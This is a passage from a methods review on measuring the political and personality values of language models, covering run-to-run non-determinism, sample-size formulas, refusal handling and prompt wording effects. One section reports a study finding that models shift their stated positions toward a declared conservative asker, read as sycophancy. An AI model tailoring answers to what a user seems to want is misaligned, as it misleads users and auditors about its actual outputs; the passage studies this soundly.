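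Both versions of the birthplace are correct, so that difference was harmless. When a model reasons through a moral dilemma, an early difference could decide which consideration it takes up first, and that could change its final choice. A researcher who records only the final choice would see that the model seems undecided on the item, but could not tell where the answers began to differ.

### How often it happens

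Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested five hosted models on eight multiple-choice tasks, with and without worked examples in the prompt. They ran every combination ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. They then calculated the percentage of questions on which all ten runs agreed, comparing first the raw text and then only the answer extracted from it. The table gives these percentages for two of the models when the prompt included examples.

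| Task | GPT-4o, same answer | GPT-4o, same text | Llama-3-70B, same answer | Llama-3-70B, same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 99.6 | 46.0 | 98.4 | 64.0 |
| Humorous edits of names | 95.2 | 0.0 | 94.4 | 10.8 |
| Professional accounting | 66.7 | 4.6 | 69.5 | 0.0 |
| College mathematics | 50.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |

The extracted answers were much steadier than the wording, and longer outputs were less stable on both measures, as expected from the mechanism. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs. Atil and colleagues also report a gap of about 70 points, but they calculated it by taking the best or worst of the ten answers to each question separately, and no single run scored that high or that low.

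They couldn't inspect the hosted systems, so they could only guess at the cause. Two side experiments fit the batch explanation. Llama-3-8B gave identical results every time when they ran it on their own GPUs with the usual speed optimisations switched off. A version of GPT-3.5 that they had fine-tuned also varied less than the standard one, possibly because no other users were sending requests to it.

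Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, ran everyday writing prompts, such as summaries and gardening advice, 20 to 30 times each. At temperature zero, the number of different texts divided by the number of runs averaged 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI hosts, and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine. Even a perfectly repeatable model would score between 0.03 and 0.05, because its single text still counts. A score of 0.24 means five to seven different texts per prompt. Nicholson suggests it means that a second request gives a new text 24% of the time, but that rate depends on how often each text appears. If 30 runs produced one text 24 times and six others once each, two runs would differ 37% of the time. If the seven texts were about equally common, two runs would differ 89% of the time.

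The local result is also puzzling. Nicholson ran Llama with a batch size of one and fixed seeds, so if batching were the cause, each prompt should have produced a single text, but the score works out at two or three. Reuse of stored results between requests could explain this, since the first request would then go through a slightly different calculation from the rest, but Nicholson doesn't say whether this feature was on. Nicholson also lists the model as the "Llama 3 8B base model released in May 2025", but Meta released both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 in 2024, so it is hard to tell which model produced the 0.09.

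GPT-5 doesn't accept a temperature setting, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* instead reports three runs of a software-testing task. The success rate stayed close to 96% in all three, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how many identical items a model can count reliably. They repeated the measurement on ten models, nine of which offered no temperature control. Over five repeats, the standard deviation of the limit in those nine was between 0.7% and 6% of its value. The variation in both studies includes ordinary sampling as well as rounding effects, and the two can't be separated from outside the model.

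### What this implies for value scores

These studies measured wording, accuracy or counting, and none gave a model a value probe. Comparing wording overstates how much questionnaire results vary, because "I agree" and "My answer is: agree" earn the same score. Accuracy is a closer guide, but it comes from questions with a right answer. Atil and colleagues found that, with examples in the prompt, models were steadier on tasks where they were more accurate. Value questions have no right answer, so a model may be closer to a tie between options, though some models, such as the Gemma 3 models that Debevc and colleagues tested, are rarely close to one.

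If about 5% of answers on the Political Compass changed at some point in ten runs, as GPT-4o's did on the humorous edits, that would be about three of the 62 statements, and probably one of the 18 economic ones. One changed economic answer usually moves the score by about a point or less, well below the four-point gap between published economic scores for versions of GPT-3.5. The mathematics results suggest greater instability for a model that reasons at length before each answer. If half its answers changed, nine economic statements would be unstable, and a single greedy run would give little information about the exact coordinate.

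Rounding errors have no political direction, so changed answers on different items should partly cancel in the total score. A shift in the same direction in every run suggests another cause, such as an undocumented change to the service. Runs a few minutes apart may also agree more than runs on different days, because the server load may be similar. This follows from the mechanism, but the studies above don't test it.

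### Open models on local hardware

A researcher who downloads a model and runs it locally can control the batch and keep out other users' requests. The deterministic routines from Thinking Machines Lab remove the dependence on the batch but are slower. In the lab's test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best deterministic version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode, built on the lab's work, for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models.

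These measures only hold within one computing environment. A different GPU, or a different version of PyTorch (the software library that performs the calculations), can return slightly different values from the same weights. Licht (2026) measured how large such differences are in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*. He had used three open Qwen models, all with greedy decoding, to rate from 1 to 9 how emotionally aroused Canadian members of parliament appeared in videos of their speeches. In February 2026 he repeated the test on a new GPU with newer software libraries.

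The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.96, 0.97 and 0.996. On a scale from 0 to 1, a video's score typically changed by 0.013 to 0.033, and the average score did not change. Scores changed least for the one model that doesn't use a mixture-of-experts design. Licht had expected this, because mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many specialised parts, and a small numerical change can send it to a different part. Three models are too few to confirm this explanation, and because the GPU and the libraries changed together, the test can't separate their effects.

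Licht's scores change smoothly because they are averages weighted by the probabilities of the rating options. If 50 questionnaire items each moved by 0.033 in independent directions, their average would move by about 0.005. A greedy answer to a near-tied item would jump by a whole answer option. The same environment update could therefore barely affect the scores of a researcher who recorded probabilities but visibly change those of a researcher who recorded final choices.

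In their paper on replication in political science, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling reran the same text-labelling tasks over several months. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) report in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* that the models' results generally varied more between runs than those of paid human coders. The exception was an open Llama model on a local machine, which varied less than the humans. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the study compared several models with a single pool of coders, and that several pools might have looked less stable, but they accept the advantage of open weights.

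### What to record

Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, whose advice Licht goes through point by point, recommend that researchers prefer open models they can store and rerun, and use closed ones only with a stated reason. They also recommend repeating one's own measurements over time, reporting how much the results vary, and attaching an estimate of uncertainty to the model's output. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera would also judge a rerun by whether it recovers the same distribution of results instead of identical output. This standard is more realistic for a hosted model, since nobody outside the company can recreate the load on its servers. It also requires more from the original study, because a later researcher can't compare distributions if the study reports only an average.

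Barrie and Spirling are also among the authors of a checklist called GUIDE-LLM, which Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *A Reporting Checklist for Large Language Models in Behavioural Science*, offer as a common standard for describing how a study used language models and why. For a value probe, the record should include at least the following:

- The exact model identifier. For a hosted model this is the dated snapshot, if one exists. For open weights it is the specific revision of the files and their numerical precision.
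- The date and time of every run, because load and software can change between runs.
- The provider that actually answered, if the requests went through an intermediary such as OpenRouter.
- The system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's question), or a note that there was none, and the full text of each request.
- The sampling settings, including temperature, top-p, seed and maximum length, and whether the provider accepted or ignored each of them.
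- The reasoning setting, such as the thinking mode or the token budget for it.
- For local runs, the GPU model, the driver and library versions, the serving program, the batch size and whether the program reuses stored results. For hosted runs, a statement that these are unknown.
- Every raw answer, including refusals and failed requests, along with the code that turned the answers into scores. Atil and colleagues warn that their own extraction code contains many hand-written rules and that a repeat of the experiment might not give exactly the same accuracy. Anyone who has the raw answers can at least score them again.

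## How many times to repeat the test

Even a fully recorded run is only one sample of the answers a model could have given. By repeating the identical prompt, researchers can estimate the model's mean score and the spread of single runs around it, and identify the items on which the model changes its answer.

All of this assumes that each run starts afresh. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends a separate session for every run, through the provider's programming interface (API). On a chat website, stored memories or custom instructions can carry over from one run to the next. Some software between the researcher and the model also stores replies and returns them when a prompt is repeated, which would make any model look perfectly stable. According to Lin, OpenAI and Anthropic did not do this at the time of writing, but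 intermediary services and home-made tools may. Researchers can switch this storage off or add a unique identifier to each prompt. Switching it off seems cleaner, because an identifier makes the prompts slightly different.

### From spread to number of runs

If single runs have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of s, the mean of n runs has a *standard error* of s/√n, which is its typical distance from the model's true mean. With s = 0.5 points on the Political Compass, the standard error is 0.22 after five runs, 0.11 after 20 and 0.05 after 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

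A comparison of two models has to allow for the uncertainty of both means. With n runs of each, their difference has a standard error of s√(2/n). If the models are really the same, chance pushes the observed difference beyond 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for a two-sided test. A true difference d has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold if the test is to detect it in 80% of experiments. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the planning formula:

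n ≈ 15.7 s² / d² runs per model

| Spread of single runs (s) | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 63 |
| 1.0 | 16 | 63 | 252 |

The smallest run counts in the table are too low, because the formula treats s as known. With four runs per model and s = 0.5, a standard t-test would detect a 1-point gap only about two times in three, and reaching 80% takes six runs. From 16 runs upwards, the formula is off by about one run. The formula can also be rearranged to give the minimum detectable difference, which is about 4s/√n, or roughly 0.45 points for 20 runs per model at s = 0.5.

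In practice, s varies a lot between models. Sakhawat and colleagues ran the Political Compass ten times on each of their 26 models at temperature 0.7. The run-to-run spreads they reported ranged from 0.19 for Gemma 2 27B to 1.02 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Command R, with GPT-4o at 0.52. If these spreads are used as s, detecting a half-point gap takes 3 runs for Gemma 2 27B, 17 for GPT-4o and 66 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These run counts are only a rough guide, because the paper describes the spread once as a standard deviation and once as the average distance from the model's mean position on both axes.

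A small pilot study does not give a precise estimate of s either. If ten pilot runs give s = 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is about 0.34 to 0.91, and the number of runs needed to detect a half-point gap could be anywhere from 8 to 53. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which measures how unstable models are on reasoning tasks, used a power analysis to find that nine runs were enough to show that the variance exceeded a set limit. It collected 30 to leave room for more demanding analyses.

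When there is no second model to compare, Lin suggests between 5 and 100 runs, or a precision target fixed in advance, such as continuing until the 95% confidence interval for the mean is within ±0.2 on a five-point scale. That takes about 9 runs if s is 0.3 and about 25 if s is 0.5. It is legitimate to stop once the interval is narrow enough, but not as soon as a difference becomes significant, because repeated checking makes a false positive more likely.

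### Why a flat curve can mislead

Many researchers choose the number of runs by plotting the result as runs accumulate and stopping where the line flattens. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) accepts this as an alternative to a power analysis. In *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026), a model rated a single image 5,000 times, and the spread fell in proportion to 1/√N as the researchers drew larger subsets of the runs. They chose 50 runs, where the slope became very small. But a 1/√N curve has no natural stopping point, and going from 50 runs to 200 still halves the error. Whether that matters depends on the size of the differences under study.

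The method has a second weakness when the total number of runs is small. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which counts how often AI search engines mention a brand, ran each prompt ten times and estimated the error from subsets of those runs. The paper warns that a subset of nine will look more precise than nine new runs would be. The subsets overlap almost completely, so the apparent error is only about a third of the true one. A running mean has the same defect, because it always ends at the mean of all the runs, even if that mean is far from the true value.

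### Twenty runs of eleven models

Hanna and Hanna (2026), in *Stability and Political Orientation of International LLMs*, gave the Political Compass in French to eleven models from seven companies, 20 times each. They put all 62 statements in a single prompt and required 62 numbered answers from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"), without comment. They also told the model to choose the position it considered most justified and not to answer as a neutral observer.

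For most models the running mean settled within 5 to 10 runs. LLaMA 3.1 and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek took longer on the economic axis. If s is 0.5, the mean of ten runs is typically 0.16 points from the true value, which is hard to see on an axis 20 points wide. Five to ten runs are therefore enough to place most of these models on the chart, but by the planning formula, separating two models half a point apart takes 16 runs per model.

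Stability varied much more between models than the running means suggest. Qwen gave the same answer in all 20 runs to 53 of the 62 statements, Mistral to 47, ChatGPT to 30 and LLaMA 3.1 to only four. On "My country, right or wrong", LLaMA 3.1's answers had a standard deviation of 1.32. Picking among the four options at random would give about 1.1, so the model's answers must have varied between opposite ends of the scale. The other models' answers mostly varied between neighbouring options, though these can lie on opposite sides of an issue. For example, ChatGPT agreed 11 times and disagreed 9 times with the statement that land should not be a commodity.

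The steadiest statements concerned social norms, such as whether people with serious hereditary disabilities should be allowed to have children, where 219 of the 220 answers were "strongly disagree". Hanna and Hanna write that ten statements received identical answers from every model, but their table shows no statement on which all eleven models were constant, and only four on which ten were. Even 20 identical answers don't show that a model always answers the same way, because a model that gives a different answer 10% of the time will still produce 20 identical answers in about one case in eight.

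Their ranking of the most variable statements also needs careful interpretation because it pools all the models' answers. The top-ranked statement is that those who can pay should have the right to better medical care. Grok 4.2 strongly agreed with it in every run, Gemini always disagreed and LLaMA 4 always strongly disagreed. Most of the variability for this statement comes from consistent differences between models rather than from changes between runs of the same model.

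Hanna and Hanna compared the models with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which replaces the scores by their ranks. They report that model identity explains 75% of the variance on the economic axis and 82% on the social axis, although strictly these are shares of the variance in ranks. Sakhawat and colleagues used the scores themselves and found 90% and 96% for their 26 models. After correction for multiple testing, 38 of Hanna and Hanna's 55 pairs of models differed significantly on the economic axis and 41 on the social axis. They write that Grok 4.2 differs from every other model on both axes, but their table of tests shows no significant difference between it and LLaMA 3.1 on the social axis.

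The design limits what can be concluded from these differences. There was one prompt, so the 20 runs don't measure the variance between wordings. The model also wrote all 62 answers in one response, with its earlier answers in context. Some services chose the underlying model automatically, and ChatGPT appears in the study as "GPT‑4.1 / GPT‑4o (auto)", so its 20 runs may mix versions. A third-party website supplied the three LLaMA models. Its LLaMA 4 differed significantly on both axes from Meta's own assistant, which Hanna and Hanna list as based on LLaMA 4. The two may use different versions, but a hidden system prompt or different settings in the interface could also explain the gap. The services were distinguishable as Hanna and Hanna tested them, but the underlying models may not be.

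### Two million personality answers

A much larger study, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025; appeared at AAAI 2026), reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The researchers collected more than two million answers from 25 open models, which rated themselves from 1 to 5 on 71 items, such as "Is talkative", from two personality questionnaires. In the main experiment, the researchers asked the questions one at a time in a continuing conversation, in 250 random orders and at temperature zero.

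Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 for individual questions. A model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time and the neighbouring one 10% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.3. Rewriting the questions to suit a language model (for example, "Leans towards a critical tone" instead of "Tends to find fault with others") did not reduce the variability.

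Reasoning usually increased the variation between runs. GPT-OSS models varied more as their reasoning effort went up, and Qwen 3, DeepSeek and Claude models varied more with reasoning than without. The comparison used temperature 0.6, so sampling also contributed. In the GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 models, the final answer token generally became more certain as well. Tosato and colleagues infer that the models write different justifications in different runs and then give a high probability to whatever answer follows. This explanation is plausible, and it means that a high probability on the final token doesn't prove that the answer is stable. However, Debevc and colleagues found that reasoning narrowed the spread of Qwen 3's total scores on the Political Compass, so the effect may not carry over from single personality items to political scores.

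### Why the two pictures differ

The main reason is that Tosato and colleagues measured the spread of single answers, while Hanna and Hanna's main results concern total scores. Independent changes on separate items partly cancel, so if nine items each have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) shows the same contrast in 50 models. Three items appeared twice with identical prompts, and the two answers matched in 70.5% of cases. Each model also gave two sets of answers to 35 other items that several questionnaires shared, and the models' averages over the two sets correlated at 0.915.

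Hanna and Hanna repeated an identical prompt, so the spread in their scores comes mainly from sampling. Tosato and colleagues instead shuffled the questions at temperature zero, so most of their spread comes from changes in the conversation before each question. Twenty runs with the statements in a fixed order could not have detected that effect, even if the scores looked stable.

Finally, the studies judged stability by different standards. Hanna and Hanna compared each model's variation with the differences between models, while Tosato and colleagues asked whether a model is predictable enough for uses such as healthcare. A relative measure can make a steady model look unstable when there is little other variation to compare with. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered survey questions three times for each simulated respondent. Run-to-run variation made up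 35.5% of the variance for political interest, against 5.3% for personal responsibility to reduce climate change. Yet all three answers on political interest were identical for 88.2% of the respondents. The simulated respondents barely differed in political interest, so even rare changes between runs made up a large share of the small total variance.

Both findings can be true because a model's total score may be steady enough to rank it against other models even when its answers to individual questions are not. A claim such as "this model opposes tariffs" therefore needs repeated answers to the question about tariffs, even if the total score is stable.

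### What a hundred runs add

In *More human than human*, an early and influential study, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) asked every Political Compass question 100 times, far more than most studies do, to average out the randomness in the model's answers. They shuffled the question order in each round so that a fixed sequence could not bias the answers. They then computed the mean answer to each question with 1,000 *bootstrap* samples, which are random redraws of the 100 answers with replacement. For a simple mean, the bootstrap gives nearly the same standard error as s/√n, so the precision came from the 100 rounds, and more resampling could not have made up for running fewer.

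They used these means to compare the model's default answers to the 62 questions with those it gave as an average Democrat or Republican. This comparison doesn't depend on the compass's scoring. The default answers were closer to the Democratic ones in the American version, to those of Lula's supporters in the Brazilian version and to the Labour Party's in the British version.

Repeating a test reduces sampling noise but does not remove the effects of the prompt. Each of the three versions was run for 100 rounds. On a scale from 0 to 3, the default answer to the first statement, about globalisation, averaged 1.78 in the American version, 2.13 in the Brazilian and 2.06 in the British. The standard errors were below 0.1, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the lower American figure. The prompt is a more likely explanation, because each version also asked, in the same reply, how supporters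 of that country's two camps would answer.

The choice of questions also adds uncertainty, which more runs can't reduce. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports the standard deviation over its four runs separately from an interval obtained by resampling the 62 statements. The interval shows how much the result depends on which statements the questionnaire contains.

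One hundred runs are most useful for unstable models and for rare answers. If a model never gives a certain answer in 20 runs, the true rate of that answer could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). If the answer never appears in 100 runs, the limit falls to 3%. For the mean score of a steady model, it would usually be better to use the extra 80 runs to test other wordings.

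### One question at a time or one conversation

Researchers can put all the statements in one prompt, as Hanna and Hanna did, or ask them in turn within one conversation, as in the main experiment by Tosato and colleagues. They can also open a new session for each question, as Barmettler did by sending every policy question as its own request.

Tosato and colleagues compared the last two arrangements directly, using paraphrased questions. Keeping the conversation history made the four models with at least 50 billion parameters more consistent but greatly increased the variability of the 19 smaller ones. Perhaps larger models keep their answers consistent with earlier ones, while smaller models are more easily disrupted by the growing text.

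Asking the statements in one response or conversation also changes the statistics. Suppose a model wavers evenly between two neighbouring options on five economic statements, and each switch moves its compass score by 0.37 points. If the five answers vary independently, as they should in separate sessions, the total has a standard deviation of about 0.41. If one early answer pulls all the others the same way, the standard deviation is 0.93 and a comparison needs five times as many runs, even though the spread on each item is the same. For statements asked together, the independent unit is therefore the whole run. Treating 20 runs of 62 statements as 1,240 separate observations makes the error bars too narrow, a mistake Lin calls pseudoreplication.

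Asking each statement in a separate session keeps earlier answers from affecting later ones, but it is expensive. Hanna and Hanna's design took 220 requests, and asking each statement separately would have taken 13,640. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tests models on personality questionnaires, limited some of its item-by-item GPT-4 runs to one family of questionnaires because of the cost. A cheaper compromise is to ask every item a few times in separate sessions and use the remaining requests for items whose answers change. Asking the statements in one conversation makes sense when the research question is about long chats, and their order should then vary between runs.

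### Refusals and invalid answers

Some requests produce no usable answer, and the rule for handling them can shift a score as much as the number of runs does. Tosato and colleagues discarded a whole run if a single answer was invalid. This removed few runs, because their prompt demanded a single digit and told the model to guess if unsure. The extended version of *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* reports losing at most 0.35% of runs in any experiment. The same rule would discard too many runs in many political tests. If a model refuses 1% of items independently, 46% of its 62-item runs contain a refusal. If it refuses 5%, 96% do.

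Dropping only the refused items is safe if refusals are unrelated to the answers the model would have given, but the evidence suggests that refusals are often related to the content. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that the share of missing answers varied with the model and the experimental condition. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with respondents to the European Social Survey and left out any question that at least one model refused completely. This keeps the models comparable but removes some of the most politically telling questions, including the two that people most often declined to answer, which asked where they place themselves on the left–right scale and whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work.

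Filling the gaps with the neutral midpoint creates a different error. If two models score −4 on every statement they answer but one refuses half the statements, midpoint scoring gives that one −2, and the two-point difference comes entirely from refusals. Barmettler used the midpoint for unreadable answers to the Smartvote questionnaire, but also checked that the main result held with other values. That study excluded models that refused too often, leaving 66 of 72. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the referendum questions in the main condition and dropped out of that comparison. Any ambiguous or multi-paragraph reply to a referendum question counted as a refusal, so the refusal rate partly reflects the parsing rule.

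Refusals can also be a finding. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, counts them as a separate outcome, including replies that discuss the question without taking a position. In his experiment, Claude answered strongly conservative users' questions about abortion 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else's, so an average of its stated positions would describe a small and unusual part of its behaviour. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) identifies the same problem in tests for social bias, where scorers remove refusals before they look for unequal treatment. Hanna and Hanna left Claude out of their comparison because it would not give the numerical answers they asked for. They report this as a result, but their conclusions about stability cover only models that accepted the prompt.

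A sensible protocol separates technical failures from refusals. Researchers can resend a request that timed out, as long as they log it. But if they resend a refused question until the model answers, they record only the rare occasions when it complies. It is better to publish the refusal rate for each model and item, and to report three scores: one from the answered items alone, one with every refusal counted as the most left-wing option, and one with every refusal counted as the most right-wing. On the Political Compass, each refused economic statement widens the range between the two extreme scores by about 1.1 points, so three refusals make it more than three points wide. Extra runs will not narrow it if the model refuses the same statements every time.

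## Varying the wording, order and format of the questions

A researcher who repeats one prompt 100 times learns a great deal about that prompt, but not how the score would change with different wording. How much this matters depends on the standard deviation of single runs, s, and the standard deviation, b, of the mean scores that different wordings of the same test would produce.

### A narrow interval around one prompt

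Suppose a researcher draws k wordings at random from the many that mean the same thing and runs each one m times. The average of all the runs typically misses the model's mean over all such wordings by

error = √(b²/k + s²/(k·m))

Adding runs of the same wording shrinks only the second term. With b = 0.6 and s = 0.5 points on the Political Compass, the formula gives:

| Design | Total runs | Error |
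|---|---|---|
| 100 runs of one wording | 100 | 0.60 |
| 4 runs of each of 5 wordings | 20 | 0.29 |
| 1 run of each of 20 wordings | 20 | 0.17 |
| 5 runs of each of 20 wordings | 100 | 0.14 |
| 1 run of each of 100 wordings | 100 | 0.08 |

The researcher who runs one wording 100 times calculates a standard error of 0.05 and reports a 95% interval of ±0.10. The real error is twelve times the calculated one, and the interval contains the model's average over wordings only about 13% of the time. A researcher who runs 20 wordings once each has an error of 0.17 and can estimate it from the differences among the 20 results.

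The narrow interval is still correct for the one prompt. If a company wants to know how its chatbot answers under the exact instructions it will ship with, running that prompt 100 times is the right design. But presenting the result as the model's general position is a mistake.

### Ten ways to ask for an opinion

Much of the criticism of single-prompt tests goes back to Röttger and colleagues, who wrote ten versions of the line that introduces each Political Compass statement. One version, for example, changed "What is your opinion on the following proposition" to "What is your view on the following proposition". They kept the rest of the prompt the same and ran the ten versions at temperature zero on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, the two models that most reliably picked one of the four options.

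Mistral scored (−3.6, −5.2) when the prompt asked for its "perspective" and (−6.0, −3.5) when it asked how the model "perceives" the statement. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) for "perceives" and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to state its opinion. These are the two most distant of ten results for each model, so a typical pair of wordings differs by less. Ten draws from a normal distribution span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so gaps of 1.7 to 2.5 points on an axis suggest a standard deviation between wordings of roughly 0.55 to 0.8. The 0.6 used in the calculation above is therefore realistic for these two models.

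Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings, but their answers to individual statements were less stable. Depending on the wording, Mistral switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5 on 23. Greedy decoding probably raised these counts, since a small shift between two nearly tied answers can reverse the response. Kamal and colleagues also found that prompt phrasing significantly affects Political Compass scores.

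The answer format had an even larger effect. Most models need an instruction such as "you have to pick one of the four options" to take the test at all. Without it, Zephyr and three of the four GPT versions gave no valid answer to any statement, and even the most compliant model, an early Mistral 7B, gave none about a quarter of the time. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid replies and found that 63% argued both sides and only 6% were refusals. Forcing a choice makes a model take a position where it would otherwise have argued both sides.

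They then asked the same two models to take a clear stance on each statement in a piece of writing, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in writing, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. The written answers were further to the right economically and more libertarian socially. A general tendency to disagree in essays could explain much of the social shift, because disagreement counts as libertarian on most of the social statements. In that case, the scoring formula would have counted a change in how readily the models disagree as a change in their politics.

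### Option order, scales and the neutral answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar effects in five models much larger than Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, which are weak by current standards. The five included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They took 180 survey questions with human answers from 15 countries and changed only the order of the four options (most to least or least to most) and the form of the answer (a number or the full text of the option). They ran every query three times at temperature zero.

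On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers of the 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114. Changing the presentation often shifted a model's answers by more than that. This threshold is fairly easy to exceed, because a model that picks one of four options moves by 0.33 whenever it switches to the next one, while a country's average combines many people's answers and changes gradually. If the model switches on a third of the questions, its average movement is already 0.11. The comparison still matters for the common claim that a model resembles one country more than another, because changing the option order can shift the model's answers by more than the countries differ.

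Khan and colleagues also tested preferences indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated 600 such pairs. Asking for reasons before the rating had the largest effect, up to 0.77 on a scale from −1 to +1, for long-term versus short-term orientation. Changing the rater's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach shifted ratings by up to 0.37. Switching between four, five and six answer options moved them by less than 0.09. None of these changes had a large effect on the cultural dimension of power distance.

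The last experiment by Khan and colleagues concerns a widely discussed claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. That result came from forced choices between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about every pair of 11 countries. The model again ranked the countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option. When a five-point scale let it answer "no preference", it did so in every comparison, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

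The ranking may be real despite the neutral answers, because a forced choice can detect a slight lean that a neutral option hides. But the forced format, like greedy decoding, also makes a slight lean look like a firm preference. A study that used only one of the two scales would have reported either a strict hierarchy or perfect equality.

### Who seems to be asking

A prompt can also influence the answer by suggesting who wrote it. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel tested this in April 2026 on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They kept the question and answer options fixed and sometimes added an opening sentence, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." For 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, they measured how far each model's answers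 were from those of each party's supporters.

With no opening sentence, the models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. A conservative opening sentence lowered that to between 14% and 43% and increased the average distance from Democrats' answers by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat changed that distance by only about 0.01, and one from a neutral university researcher changed almost nothing.

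The main experiment used one answer at temperature 1 for each case (a combination of question, model and condition), so Törnberg and Schimmel checked whether chance could have produced the pattern. They collected three more answers per case (27,000 requests) and one at temperature 0 (9,000). Repeated answers within a case had a mean standard deviation of 0.021, about a seventh of the shift that the conservative cue caused, and more than half the cases did not vary. The gap between the effects of the two partisan cues, averaged over the models, was 0.159 with single answers, 0.150 with four answers and 0.161 at temperature 0. Averaging four answers instead of using one changed the gap by no more than 0.023 for any model.

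A researcher who ran only the default prompt would have seen the same agreement between single, repeated and greedy answers, and could easily have concluded that each model has a fixed position. Repeated runs make the measurement of the cue's effect more reliable, but they would not have revealed the effect without a change to the prompt.

(The largest differences between the single answers and the average of four look too big for independent noise spread over 500 questions. Perhaps a different set of answers was unreadable in each session, or the services changed slightly in between.)

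The reason for the shift is less clear. Törnberg and Schimmel see it as *sycophancy*, a tendency to give users the answer they seem to want. When they asked the models which option the default asker hoped to hear, the models named the Democratic one 75% of the time, against 87% for a declared progressive and 19% for a declared conservative. But a model could also read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably happens to some extent. Introducing the asker as a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, which avoids this ambiguity, produced a smaller shift in the same direction. This makes it more plausible that the models adapt to the asker, though the 0.15 probably overstates how much.

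The default prompt was also close to what ordinary people might send. On the 30 most partisan questions, introducing the asker as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American" moved the distance by at most 0.035, compared with 0.47 for the conservative cue. The usual left lean therefore depends on whether the asker is a declared conservative, but not on the model taking the asker for an academic.

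### Why the shares of variance disagree

In July 2026, *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* reported that the prompt explains nearly all of the differences in results and the model almost none. Bućan and colleagues gave seven leading models a 70-item political questionnaire under 13 conditions, ten times each at temperature 0.7, for a total of 63,700 answers. One condition had no special instruction. In the other 12, a system prompt of 70 to 250 words described a political persona, such as a radical economic leftist or a hardline social authoritarian, and told the model that it held those beliefs.

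They then split the variance of the scores using *eta squared* (η²), the share of the total variance associated with a given factor. The persona accounted for 88% on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis, which runs from tradition to progress. The choice of model accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%. The interaction between the two accounted for another 8.4% and 5.1%, meaning that the personas shifted some models' scores more than others. Differences between runs accounted for the remaining 1% or so on each axis.

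Sakhawat and colleagues had found almost the reverse. They gave seven models three political questionnaires under ten wordings based on those of Röttger and colleagues. Model identity explained between 90% and 98% of the variance on the five axes they list, and wording between 0.4% and 1.7%. Bućan and colleagues say the results differ because their own study varied the persona and kept the wording fixed, while Sakhawat and colleagues did the opposite.

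The table below uses invented numbers to show the effect of the design. The standard deviation is always 0.5 points across runs and 0.6 across wordings. Only the choice of models and prompts differs.

| What the study includes | Models | Wordings | Personas | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied models (SD 2), one prompt | 94% | – | – | 6% |
| Varied models (SD 2), many wordings | 87% | 8% | – | 5% |
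| Similar models (SD 0.5), many wordings | 29% | 42% | – | 29% |
| Varied models (SD 2), strong personas (SD 7), one wording | 8% | – | 92% | under 1% |

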